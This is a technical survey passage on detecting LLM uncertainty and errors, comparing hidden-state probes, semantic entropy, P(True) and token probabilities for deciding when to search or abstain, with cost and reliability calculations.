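The paper reports about nine steps per chain of reasoning and 127 tokens per step, or about 1,100 tokens per chain, which is hard to reconcile with its reported average of 9,489 tokens per question. This discrepancy makes it unclear how often the system checks the model's confidence, though it doesn't undermine the comparison with random timing.

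### Internal readings as training rewards

Search agents are models that issue their own search queries. They are usually trained by reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on questions and receives a reward for each attempt. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the model gains nothing by skipping a search it doesn't need. *Search-G1* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses probes to reward searches that were necessary and useful.

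One probe reads the hidden state at the end of the prompt and gives b, the chance that the model could answer correctly without documents. The other reads the hidden state at the final answer and gives d, the chance that the answer would change if someone deleted the retrieved documents. A low d suggests that the model searched and then answered from memory anyway. For a correct answer, the reward is

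- after searching: 1 + λd(1 − b) − ηc
- without searching: 1 + αb

where λ, η and α are constants and c is 1 if the model searched more than once. Wrong answers always receive less than correct ones.

Suppose λ and α are both 0.5, η is 0.1, and d is 0.9 whenever the model searches. On a question the model almost certainly knows (b = 0.9), a correct direct answer earns 1.45 and a correct answer after one search earns about 1.05. On an obscure question (b = 0.1), a correct direct answer earns 1.05 and a correct answer after one search earns about 1.41. A second search would reduce the latter to about 1.31.

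The probes are needed only during training. Afterwards the model decides when to issue a query, with no external threshold. The version built on Qwen2.5-7B got 51.2% of Natural Questions exactly right with 1.86 searches per question. Search-R1, an earlier method that mainly rewards correct answers, got 41.7% with 3.09 searches. The best competing method got 49.5%, and the confidence intervals for the comparison with the strongest competing methods include zero, so the reduction in searches is more convincing than the gain in accuracy. Nearly two searches per question is still a lot for a dataset of mostly simple questions.

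Training a model changes its hidden states and what it can answer, so a probe fitted beforehand goes out of date. By checkpoint 150, the original closed-book probe's AUROC on 2Wiki was 0.48 for the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.50 for the 7-billion-parameter model. New probes fitted to the updated models scored 0.79 and 0.80. Cheng and colleagues refit both probes every 25 training updates, using 300 questions set aside for this purpose.

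The same risk applies to an ordinary retrieval trigger. If a developer fine-tunes a model but keeps the old probe, the trigger may become no better than chance, with no obvious sign of failure. Leaving the probes unchanged had a modest effect on Search-G1. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on 2Wiki fell from 47.5% to 46.6%, and its searches rose from 2.5 to 2.8 per question.

### An agent's own history

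Agents that work on long tasks also have to retrieve information from earlier in the task. When the record of a task grows too long, the system condenses it, and the agent may later need a detail that was lost. In *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested whether the hidden state just before an agent's next action could predict these needs.

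A language model labelled 72,912 decision points from 2,521 runs. A linear probe on the final hidden state predicted when the record needed condensing (AUROC 0.83) and when the agent needed something from earlier (0.77). Predictions from simple facts, such as the length of the record, scored 0.76 and 0.55. The probe's advantage was therefore much larger for recall than for condensing.

These labels come from another model's judgment of what the agent needed, so they don't show that recalling the information would have improved the result. The working system uses the probe only to decide when to condense. It looks up old information by other means, and the recall probe has not been tested for triggering lookups while the agent runs.

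### From benchmarks to products

Search-G1 has the clearest link to a commercial assistant. Several of its authors work at Tencent, and the research was part of a programme run with the search team for Yuanbao, the company's AI assistant. The paper reports benchmark tests and doesn't claim that Yuanbao uses the method.

A user would find it hard to tell whether an assistant searched because a probe's score crossed a threshold or because its model had learned to issue the query itself.

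## Flagging answers after they are generated

A system that scores an answer after it is generated can assess that specific answer instead of predicting how well the model will do on the question. Suppose a model is asked who wrote a novel, and it answers Jane Austen in six of ten attempts and Charlotte Brontë in four. A pre-generation signal gives all ten attempts the same score because the prompt is the same each time, while a post-generation signal can score "Austen" above "Brontë".

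A word the model has already generated can also lead it into an error. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) gives the example of a sentence that begins "Pluto is the smallest". "Smallest" is a likely word there because Pluto used to be the smallest planet, but few ways of continuing from it are true. A 2023 version of GPT-4 completed the sentence by calling Pluto the smallest dwarf planet in the solar system, when it is the second largest. A reading of the model's internal states at the end of the sentence can reflect that choice of word, while one taken before the first word can't.

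The answer also comes with a probability for each chosen token, which shows where other tokens were nearly as likely. If the model reasoned first, the system can also check the reasoning for doubts that the final answer leaves out. *AbstentionBench* reports such omissions.

### Asking the model whether its answer is true

To compute P(True), the system gives the model a new prompt containing the question, the model's proposed answer, and two options for judging that answer, (A) true or (B) false. The system then reads the probabilities the model assigns to "(A)" and "(B)" as its reply and rescales them to add up to 1. If "(A)" has a probability of 0.6 and "(B)" 0.2, P(True) is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.

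Kadavath and colleagues found that without examples in the prompt, the scores were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 0.5. Adding 20 graded examples improved calibration more than it improved the ranking of right answers above wrong ones. Models of every size were also better at judging smaller models' answers than their own. This may be because a model's own errors are, almost by definition, plausible to it.

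Showing the model five of its own sampled answers first helped it judge one of them. The gain was large for short answers and smaller for code and mathematical solutions, where two samples are harder to compare.

### The probability of the answer

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it falls with length. A three-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9 comes to 0.73. A twelve-token sentence with the same token probabilities comes to 0.28, even if both name the same author. Systems therefore often average the logarithms:

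u = −(1/T) Σₜ ln P(aₜ | q, a₁ … aₜ₋₁)

where q is the question, aₜ is the answer's t-th token and T is the number of tokens. Both answers now have an uncertainty u of 0.105.

Averaging can hide a doubtful name among high-probability words. A twelve-token sentence with one token at probability 0.3 and eleven at 0.99 has a u of 0.11, almost the same as one with every token at 0.9. Using only the least probable token avoids this, but that token may be an unusual word instead of a doubtful fact. Azaria and Mitchell point out that a sentence's probability depends heavily on how common its words are, so a true statement about an obscure town can be less probable than a false one about Paris.

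### Agreement among samples

Agreement methods ask the same question several times and compare the answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compute the best-known measure, semantic entropy, in three steps:

1. The model writes ten answers to the question, with enough randomness for them to differ.
2. A second language model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. "Austen" and "Jane Austen wrote it" belong together.
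3. The system computes the entropy of the groups, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i.

Suppose six of ten answers name one Danish translator of *Pride and Prejudice*, three name another and one names a third. The entropy is

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. H would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed.

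This version, called discrete semantic entropy, only counts answers, so it works with models that return only text. The full version also uses token probabilities, but they seem to make little difference. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested both versions on three older open models, and their average AUROCs differed by less than 0.003. Scores based on the spread of hidden states across the samples, the kind of measure SeaKR uses, were within 0.01 of both.

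The grouping step can go wrong. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, the method separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" as answers to when a television service launched. If it similarly split the group of six translators' names into two groups of three, the entropy would rise from 0.90 to 1.31 although the answers hadn't changed.

Semantic entropy also scores the question, not any one answer. Farquhar and colleagues generate the answer they grade separately from the samples, with little randomness. In the translator example, the entropy is 0.90 whichever of the three names the user sees. The share of samples that agree with the displayed answer would be 0.6, 0.3 or 0.1, which is more informative about that answer. *SelfCheck-Eval* includes a simple method that scores a particular answer by counting how often each of its words, or a close synonym, appears across the samples. It treats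 words that rarely appear there as suspicious.

Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and datasets. P(True) and an entropy based on exact wording both averaged about 0.70, and a probe on the model's final hidden state averaged 0.69. The probe was trained on only 400 questions per dataset, so this is weak evidence against probes in general.

Disagreement between sampled answers can also trigger a search. Dhole (2025), in *To Retrieve or Not to Retrieve?*, had an old GPT-3 model draft each sentence of an answer, sampled alternatives to that sentence, and searched when they differed too much. On 75 questions from 2Wiki, the best measure of disagreement cut searches from 4.6 to 2.2 per question, while F1 fell from 0.58 to 0.56. The same measure had scored higher than constant retrieval in a trial on about 25 questions, so the samples are too small to show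 whether selective searching lowers accuracy.

### Errors that every sample repeats

Semantic entropy, like probes trained on agreement, misses wrong answers that the model repeats in every sample. Such answers have an entropy of zero. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because correct answers that the model knows well also have an entropy of zero.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge the problem and limit their claim to "confabulations", wrong answers that change with the random seed. For example, a model asked which protein variant the cancer drug sotorasib targets may answer correctly on one attempt and name a similar, wrong variant on the next. The definition excludes systematic reasoning errors and misconceptions learned from the training data.

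How much this matters depends on how many errors are of the repeated kind. Farquhar and colleagues infer that confabulations are a main category of error, because semantic entropy outperformed a probe that could in principle detect other kinds too. This inference is weak because the probe had so little training data that it might have done worse even if other kinds of error were common.

Varying the question can expose some repeated errors. Azaria and Mitchell suggest having the model rephrase the question before each attempt. Rowen, a retrieval system from 2024, compares answers across languages or models and searches when they conflict. This should catch an error that comes from one language's training data or one model's quirks, but it will miss a misconception that is common across languages and models.

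### Probes on the answer's tokens

A post-generation probe uses the same formula as a pre-generation one but reads hidden states from the answer. Azaria and Mitchell built an early one using 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as cities and chemical elements. They fed each statement to a model and saved a hidden state, then trained a small neural network on the states from five topics and tested it on the sixth. Half the statements were true, and average accuracy was 71% for one model and 83% for another. The 71% comes from the best of five layers, and the other four scored between 64% and 69%.

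Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that the signal in a long response is strongest at the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The table gives AUROCs for several post-generation signals on the same models and datasets.

| Signal | Mistral 7B: TriviaQA | Mistral 7B: maths | Llama 3 8B: TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B: maths |
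|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average raw token score | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Lowest raw token score | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Lowest raw score within the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Probe on the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

Ignoring the words around the answer improved both the token scores and the probe, which fits the dilution problem described above. But locating the exact answer in the response takes another call to a language model. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) reports that the final token is still the most common place to read internal states, and this extra call may be why.

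These probes generalised only between tasks that need similar skills, such as two kinds of factual recall. On other tasks, they did no better than token scores.

A probe trained on right and wrong answers could in principle catch repeated errors that agreement checks miss. Orgad and colleagues report that hidden states help predict what type of error a model will make, including whether it repeats one wrong answer or produces many different ones. However, *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge, not whether the result is true. If so, a probe would have difficulty distinguishing a well-remembered misconception from a fact.

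### What a system can do with a flag

The system can withhold a flagged answer, show it with a warning, or have the model try again or revise the answer after a search. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends semantic entropy as a safety gate in medical settings, where a wrong answer can do far more harm than a missing one. A warning preserves correct answers that were flagged by mistake, but it leaves the user to check whether each flagged answer is right.

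Trying again helps only if the new answer has a fair chance of being different. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right on each attempt at any question, and the system flags 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If the system replaces each flagged answer with one new attempt, accuracy rises from 60% to about 74%. But if the model always gets the same 60% of questions right and the other 40% wrong, accuracy stays at 60%, however good the flag is.

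A system could also generate several answers and use a probe to select one. Orgad and colleagues found cases where a probe could identify the correct answer from the hidden states even though the model usually gave a wrong one. If none of the generated answers is correct, only outside information can help.

### Decide Then Retrieve

*Decide Then Retrieve* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses the probability of the model's complete answer to decide whether to search. Its system, DTR, first has the model answer in a single word or phrase. DTR then computes u, the average uncertainty defined above, and keeps the answer if u is no higher than a threshold. Otherwise, it searches and has the model answer again.

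The thresholds are strict. Even the loosest, 0.01, triggers a search for a two-token answer whose tokens have probabilities of 0.98 and 0.99, which give a u of 0.015. The table gives averages over five question datasets for two Qwen2.5 models. An answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches a reference answer.

| System | 7B: searches | 7B: correct | 72B: searches | 72B: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
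| No retrieval | 0% | 22.8% | 0% | 31.9% |
| Constant retrieval | 100% | 35.8% | 100% | 38.8% |
| DTR, threshold 0.001 | 92% | 37.9% | 84% | 40.3% |
| DTR, threshold 0.01 | 84% | 37.8% | 71% | 40.3% |
| DTR without its trigger | 100% | 37.8% | 100% | 39.8% |

DTR beat constant retrieval with both models, but the last row shows that little of the gain came from the trigger. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the trigger avoided up to 16% of the searches and left accuracy unchanged. The gain in accuracy came from how DTR picks documents. It searches once with the question and once with a short passage that the model writes in reply to the question, then keeps the documents that match both.

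Keeping the two searches separate matters because the model's passage may be wrong. On HotpotQA, a method that searches with a model-written passage found 50% of the needed documents, compared with 62% for the question alone and 63% for DTR's combination. A system that revises a flagged answer should therefore be careful about using that answer as its search query.

The trigger helped most with the larger model on TriviaQA. Searching for every question, with DTR's own document selection, produced 64.6% correct answers. With the threshold at 0.01, DTR searched for 54% of the questions, and 67.2% of all answers were correct. As in the comparison by Moskvoretskii and colleagues, selective retrieval helped most on a dataset where the model could already answer many questions without retrieval.

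The paper derives that a model should search when the chance of finding the right documents, times the chance of using them correctly, exceeds the chance of answering correctly without searching. This matches the decision rule with no penalty for searching. The trigger estimates only the chance of answering correctly without searching.

### Long answers and text the user has already read

Most of these methods assume one short answer, which the system can hold back until the check is complete. When a chat application shows a long reply as the model writes it, a flag at the end comes too late, and a single score for the whole reply doesn't show which part is wrong.

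Semantic entropy can be applied to paragraphs, but the process is slow. For biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split each text into factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. This method can identify doubtful claims only after the biography is finished.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, score every token as the model writes it to detect invented entities, such as names, dates and citations. They focus on entities because each one occupies a definite stretch of text, while a broader claim may not be clear until the sentence ends.

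The training data came from long, detailed answers written by open models. A version of Claude with web search then marked each entity in them as supported or not. These labels are noisy. In a test with planted errors, the labelling process found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. The probe applies the usual formula, σ(w · h + b), to the hidden state h at each token, and an entity's score is the highest among its tokens.

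For Llama-3.3-70B, the probe separated invented from real entities in long answers with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for an adapted form of semantic entropy. It also scored 0.87 on medical questions unlike those in its training data. Training small additions to the model's layers along with the probe raised the AUROC on long answers to 0.90. This changes what the model writes, though a penalty during training can keep the change small. Probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long text, so the expensive labelling of long text is hard to avoid.

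An AUROC of 0.90 still means many false alarms. With a threshold that flags 10% of real entities, the better version caught 72% of the invented ones. In a reply with 45 real entities and 5 invented ones, it would flag about 4 of the invented entities and 4 or 5 of the real ones.

Obeso and colleagues also used the scores to make a model abstain. If any token's score crosses the threshold, the system stops the answer and outputs "I don't know". Without this check, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of SimpleQA questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. The check raised accuracy on the questions the model still answered, but reducing errors meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. Obeso and colleagues consider this loss too large for practical use.

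Even token-level flags come slightly late. The network computes a token's hidden state in the step after it chooses that token, and a name may span several tokens. An application that displays each token immediately will show part of an invented name before the flag appears. Holding back the latest 25 tokens would prevent most of this, but it would delay the text by half a second for a model that writes 50 tokens per second.

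Some errors falsely link real entities, as in "Charlotte Brontë wrote *Pride and Prejudice*". Obeso and colleagues name such errors as the main limitation of their approach. Their probes still did well on TriviaQA, where a wrong answer is often a real person or place, so the probes seem to detect more than invented entities. In a long reply, though, a false link may not be visible at any single token.

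## Cost, timing and reliability before and after answering

A system that judges an answer only after generating it wastes computation on the answers it rejects, so whether waiting is worthwhile depends largely on how long the answers are.

### What waiting costs

Suppose an answer costs a to write and v to check, and the system flags a share r of questions and runs a search for those. A system that judges beforehand writes a first answer only to the questions it doesn't flag. One that judges afterwards writes and checks an answer to every question. Leaving out the searches, the average cost per question is:

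- judging beforehand: prefill + (1 − r)a
- judging afterwards: prefill + a + v

Judging afterwards therefore adds ra + v to the total. Prefill cancels because both systems need it, and the searches cancel if both flag the same share of questions. The early probe's calculation is small enough to ignore.

The table counts the extra cost in output tokens, for a system that flags 30% of questions.

| How the system checks the answer | Extra cost, 20-token answer | Extra cost, 5,000-token reasoning trace |
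|---|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states it already has | 6 | 1,500 |
| Asking the model whether the answer is true | 30 | 2,520 |
| Ten more sampled answers | 206 | 51,500 |

The middle row assumes that the check's input is the answer plus 100 tokens of question and instructions, and that an input token costs a fifth as much as an output token.

With short answers and a probe, judging before answering saves six tokens per question, which few developers would notice. With long reasoning traces, it saves 1,500. The 1,500 figure is probably too low, because a should be the average length of the flagged answers, and Davidov and colleagues cite evidence that incorrect reasoning tends to run longer than correct reasoning. If the system checks an answer by sampling ten more, the check uses far more tokens than the discarded answers.

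Two things can shrink the difference. A system that needs the answer anyway, for example to display it with a warning, saves only v by judging beforehand. Prefill also cancels only if the early reading comes from the prompt that the model will answer. A system that asks for the model's confidence in a separate prompt has to process at least part of the input twice.

A system that judges an answer after it is written can't start searching on a flagged question until the model finishes. At 50 tokens per second, that takes 0.4 seconds for a 20-token answer and 100 seconds for a 5,000-token trace. The system could remove this delay by starting the search while the model is still writing, but then it has to search on every question.

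For questions it doesn't flag, the system finishes the answer at the same time whether it checks before or after answering. But if it checks afterward, it has to hold back the text until the check is complete, so the user sees nothing until then. This matters less with reasoning models if the application hides the reasoning, since the user has to wait for that anyway. Sampling ten more answers increases computation much more than waiting time, because a server can generate them in parallel.

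### Probes on five open models

Kale applied linear probes to five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The probes read the hidden state at the end of a prompt that asked for the model's confidence, either before it answered or afterwards, about the answer it had given. Kale used nine datasets, three each of factual questions, logic puzzles and mathematics problems.

The table also includes a distilled predictor, explained below, which uses only the early hidden state. The calibration errors come from a smaller comparison on the same models, with 600 training and 400 test questions per subject.

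| Subject | AUROC: before | Distilled | After | ECE: before | Distilled | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 | 0.156 | 0.121 | 0.104 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 | 0.231 | 0.183 | 0.153 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 | 0.275 | 0.250 | 0.224 |

Waiting improved both measures in every subject. AUROC rose least in mathematics, which is surprising because a worked solution should add more information than a short factual answer. One possible reason is that finding a mistake in a solution can be as hard as solving the problem, so the finished text may not help a model that couldn't solve it. The layer-by-layer results in mathematics fit this explanation, as the largest model gained 0.07 to 0.11 at every layer Kale tested, while the four smaller ones usually gained 0.04 or less.

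Kale reports that the later probe takes 2.2 to 2.5 times as much compute as the early one. This ratio covers only getting a confidence score and assumes the system has no use for the answers. A system that flags 30% of questions needs the other 70% of the answers anyway, so by the formula above, judging afterwards would raise its total compute by only about 20%. The ratio is also specific to the answers in this experiment and would be much higher for a 5,000-token trace.

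The text of a finished answer can help predict whether it is correct, without access to hidden states. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that when models wrote out conclusions, ten features of the text, such as length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did.

### Predicting the later reading from the earlier one

Kale's distilled predictor is an attempt to get the reliability of the later probe at the price of the early one. Building it takes three steps:

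1. The model answers the training questions, and a probe learns to predict correctness from the hidden states after the answers.
2. This probe, the teacher, gives each training question a confidence t between 0 and 1.
3. A second linear predictor learns to reproduce t from the hidden state before the answer, by minimising the sum of (ĉ − t)², where ĉ is its own output.

In use, the system runs only the second predictor. Its input doesn't include the answer, so it can't use information that was absent from the early hidden state, but training on the teacher's scores can help it make better use of the information that was there. A lucky guess and a well-known fact would both be labeled "right", whereas the teacher might score them 0.55 and 0.95, so the scores provide more information per question than the labels do.

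The improvement in calibration seems to come from the teacher's scores, not the change in fitting method. On factual questions, the predictor Kale trained on the teacher's scores had a calibration error of 0.121, compared with 0.156 for the ordinary early probe. The same kind of predictor trained on right-or-wrong labels had an error of 0.220.

The gain in AUROC is less certain. Kale chose each probe's layer by calibration, and other layers sometimes ranked the answers better. With the best-ranking layer for each model, the ordinary early probe averages an AUROC of 0.73 on factual questions, the same as the distilled predictor. Choosing layers by their test results inflates the ordinary probe's average, and the distilled predictor might also rank answers better at another layer. A developer who only needs a ranking should still try choosing the layer by AUROC before adding a teacher.

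The paper also reports that distillation closes 66.1% of the AUROC gap between the early and late probes for factual questions, 58.5% for logic and 31.7% for mathematics. The averages in the table instead give (0.731 − 0.696)/(0.756 − 0.696) = 58% for factual questions, 72% for logic and 53% for mathematics. Averaging the percentages of individual models could produce such a difference. For example, if distillation closes 0.05 of a 0.10 gap for one model and all of a 0.01 gap for another, the average of the two percentages is 75%, but distillation has closed only 55% of the total gap.

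Kale describes the method as needing few labelled questions, because a distilled predictor trained on 25 examples was better calibrated than an early probe trained on the same number. But the distilled predictor's teacher was trained on the full training set, so the predictor benefited indirectly from many more labels than the probe. With 500 examples, the distilled predictor was still better calibrated, with an error of 0.192 compared with the probe's 0.231 for Llama-3.1-8B.

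The predictors also worked on new datasets in the same subject, given enough training examples. With 500 examples, they did better than an ordinary early probe on all five models, but with 25 they did slightly worse on two of them. Kale found no consistent benefit between subjects, for example from factual questions to mathematics.

### Two older comparisons

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fully Exploiting LLM Internal States to Enhance Knowledge Boundary Perception*, also compared readings from before and after the answer. They trained small neural networks on hidden states from the middle layer of each of four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. One network used the hidden state at the question's last token, another used the state at the answer's last token, and a third used the average over all the answer's tokens. Each predicted, yes or no, whether the model's answer was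 right. Their score, called alignment, is the share of questions on which this prediction was correct.

For Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, alignment was 73.8% before the answer and 75.4% with the average over the answer. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, it rose from 72.0% to 74.0%. Ni and colleagues conclude that models can judge their knowledge well before answering and slightly better afterwards.

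The absolute figures are less impressive than they look. Llama 3 answered only 27.5% of the Natural Questions correctly, so a rule that always predicted failure would have an alignment of 72.5%. For Qwen2 7B, that rule would score 72.7%, the same as the early probe.

Other figures in the paper show that the probes separated right answers from wrong ones. If Llama 3 had answered only the questions that the early probe approved, it would have answered 17.4% of all questions, with 54% accuracy, twice its usual rate. Waiting and using the average over the answer would have raised coverage to 19.7% and accuracy to 57%.

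When the models explained their reasoning in a few sentences before answering, Llama 3's accuracy on Natural Questions rose to 44.4% and the early probe's alignment fell to 65.2%. But the rule that always predicts failure would have fallen further, to 55.7%, so the probe's lead over it grew from 1 point to nearly 10. That weighs against Ni and colleagues' view that such drops are a sign that reasoning weakens a model's sense of what it knows.

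The study also reports that more training data leaves the gap between the two readings nearly unchanged. But when the training set grew from 2,000 questions to 10,000, the average gap over the four models rose from 1.3 points to 3.2 on Natural Questions and fell from 3.9 points to 2.2 on MMLU. The study's explanations were short, so they provide little evidence about traces of thousands of tokens.

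Comparing ten sampled answers increases the computation needed to answer a question five- to tenfold. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, wanted the benefit of this comparison without generating the samples each time. They sampled answers only to create the training labels, marked each question as having high or low semantic entropy, and trained linear probes to predict the label from one hidden state.

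The probes predicted semantic entropy almost as well at the last token of the question as at the end of the answer. This is weaker evidence for early readings than the same result for correctness would be, because semantic entropy is a score for the question, and seeing one particular answer adds little to predicting it.

To detect errors, Kossen and colleagues used probes that predict semantic entropy from the model's hidden states at the end of the answer. On datasets like those in the training set, these probes did about as well as probes trained on correctness. On new datasets with short answers, they beat the correctness probes by 0.08 to 0.11 in AUROC but did worse than semantic entropy itself.

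Like Kadavath and colleagues' score, the probe's estimate changed when the model was given relevant documents. When the researchers gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer, its accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 26% to 78%. The probe's estimated chance of high entropy fell, although the probe had been trained without passages.

### Stated confidence in GPT-5.4 and Claude

Developers who can't read hidden states can still ask the model twice. Kale (2026) did this in *Beyond Calibration* with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using 750 trivia questions, 500 mathematics questions from an online forum and 400 logic puzzles.

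| Model and subject | AUROC: before | After | ECE: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Claude, trivia | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Claude, mathematics | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Claude, logic | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.47 |

The largest change was in Claude's confidence on mathematics, which went from chance to fairly informative. The experiment limited replies to 450 tokens, so some solutions may have stopped before reaching an answer. These failures are easy to recognise afterwards but hard to predict, which could account for part of the improvement. GPT-5.4 had the same limit but gained only 0.03.

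Claude's confidence on logic puzzles was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones (a lower AUROC) after it had answered than before. Kale suggests that a long chain of reasoning can create false certainty. Kale's distillation paper also reports the fall in AUROC, and its results for the two models are almost identical, although it describes a different set of questions. But it gives Claude's calibration error on logic after answering as 0.27 instead of 0.47, which would be an improvement on the error before answering, so the calibration figure is doubtful.

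*Beyond Calibration* also tests whether these patterns hold in Marathi, a language of western India. Translating the questions changed the calibration error by at most about 0.05. The models did much worse on 201 questions about local events, which Marathi speakers wrote from regional news. The AUROC was 0.52 for GPT-5.4 and 0.56 for Claude before answering, and 0.58 and 0.62 afterwards. Despite the improvement, neither measurement would be a good way to decide when to search on obscure questions like these, where a search is most likely to be needed. Kale notes that the local questions differ from the translated ones in other ways, so their local subject matter may not be the only cause of the worse results.

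In 200 wrong answers that two annotators sorted by cause, the size of the change in confidence from before answering to after didn't reliably distinguish gaps in knowledge, invented facts and faulty reasoning. Answers with invented facts had the highest average confidence, at 84% before answering and 76% after. The annotators defined this category partly by how confidently the model presented the false information, which explains some of that pattern.

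### What the AUROCs mean for users

A difference between 0.696 and 0.756 is hard to picture. It becomes easier with an assumption about how the scores are distributed. Suppose that, on some scale, the scores of correct and incorrect answers both follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that the correct ones are higher by d standard deviations. Then

d = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. To catch 80% of the errors, the system must flag every score below the point that 80% of incorrect answers fall under. The share of correct answers it wrongly flags is

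Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.8) − d)

For Kale's early probe on factual questions, d is 0.725 and Φ⁻¹(0.8) is 0.842. The share is Φ(0.117), or about 55%. The same calculation for the other probes gives:

| Correct answers wrongly flagged when catching 80% of errors | Before | Distilled | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 49% | 44% |
| Logic | 65% | 55% | 50% |
| Mathematics | 64% | 61% | 59% |

For example, on 100 factual questions of which the model would get 50 right, the early probe catches 40 of the 50 errors but also flags 27 correct answers. With the flagged answers withheld, the user receives 33 answers, 23 of them correct, so selective accuracy is about 70%. The later probe catches the same number of errors but flags 22 correct answers, five fewer, so the user receives 38 answers, 28 of them correct, and selective accuracy is about 74%.

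If the system searches instead of abstaining, a false alarm leads to an unnecessary search rather than a lost answer. The early probe is less accurate, so it triggers more searches. The formula ra + v leaves these out because it assumes that both systems flag the same share of questions, but the early probe flags about 67% and the later one 62%. Using the early probe avoids writing a first answer to the 67% it flags, which saves about 13 output tokens per question when answers have 20 tokens, but it also adds five searches per 100 questions. If a search and the second answer together cost more than about 265 output tokens, the later probe is both cheaper and more reliable. Reading a token costs less than writing one, so a search that retrieves 1,000 tokens of text could cost more or less than that.

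For reasoning traces of 5,000 tokens, the same calculation with the mathematics AUROCs gives a break-even point of about 145,000 tokens. Almost any search uses less than that, so judging early still uses fewer tokens overall.

These percentages depend on the normal assumption, and signals with the same AUROC can have very different false-alarm rates. For example, a probe that perfectly separated half of all errors from correct answers, but scored the other half exactly like correct answers, would have an AUROC of 0.75, close to that of Kale's later probe. It could catch 50% of errors with no false alarms, whereas the normal model predicts that 17% of correct answers would be flagged. To catch 80% of errors, it would have to flag 60% of correct answers, compared with 46% under the normal model. A developer with labelled questions should therefore measure the false alarms at the chosen threshold.

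### Stopping partway through the reasoning

A system doesn't have to choose between the end of the question and the end of the answer. Davidov and colleagues stop a solution at the first token where the estimated chance of success, Vₜ, falls below a fixed value:

stop if Vₜ < r⊥

Here r⊥ is the value of abstaining on a scale where a wrong answer is worth 0 and a correct one is worth 1. In terms of the earlier decision rule, r⊥ equals L/(1 + L).

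The probe is a small neural network on the final layer's hidden states. Its training data are the model's completed solutions, with every token labeled by whether the final answer was correct. A token early in a failed solution therefore gets the label "incorrect" even if the reasoning up to that point was sound. This is deliberate, because the probe is meant to predict whether the solution will eventually succeed.

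They compared it with methods that decide from the prompt alone, and with methods that check once, after 100 tokens. The table gives accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, when each method answers only 10% of the problems.

| Model | All problems answered | Best prompt-only method | Best single check | Check at every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 33% | 64% |
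| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 69% | 75% | 91% |

These are the paper's most favourable results, and they depend on declining nine problems in ten, which few applications can do. On easier school problems, the models were 87% and 88% accurate when they answered everything, and declining a tenth of the problems raised accuracy to 92%. The probe still beat every alternative at every abstention rate the paper tested.

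Reading the whole trace beat deciding early in these experiments, but they don't include a probe that reads only the finished solution, so they don't show that stopping partway is as reliable as waiting until the end. The gains are also much larger than the small advantage that Kale found for later readings in mathematics, but the two results use different measures. Accuracy on the top 10% of problems depends only on the highest scores, while AUROC counts every pair. The probe that checks each token also learned from every position in the training solutions, which gave it far more examples.

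Stopping a trace partway saved most of the tokens that deciding from the prompt would have saved. The share was 63% to 86% when the systems declined 10% of problems and 92% to 95% when they declined 90%. If the shares at 10% held for 5,000-token traces, deciding from the prompt would save an average of 500 tokens per problem, stopping partway would save 315 to 430, and checking at the end would save none.

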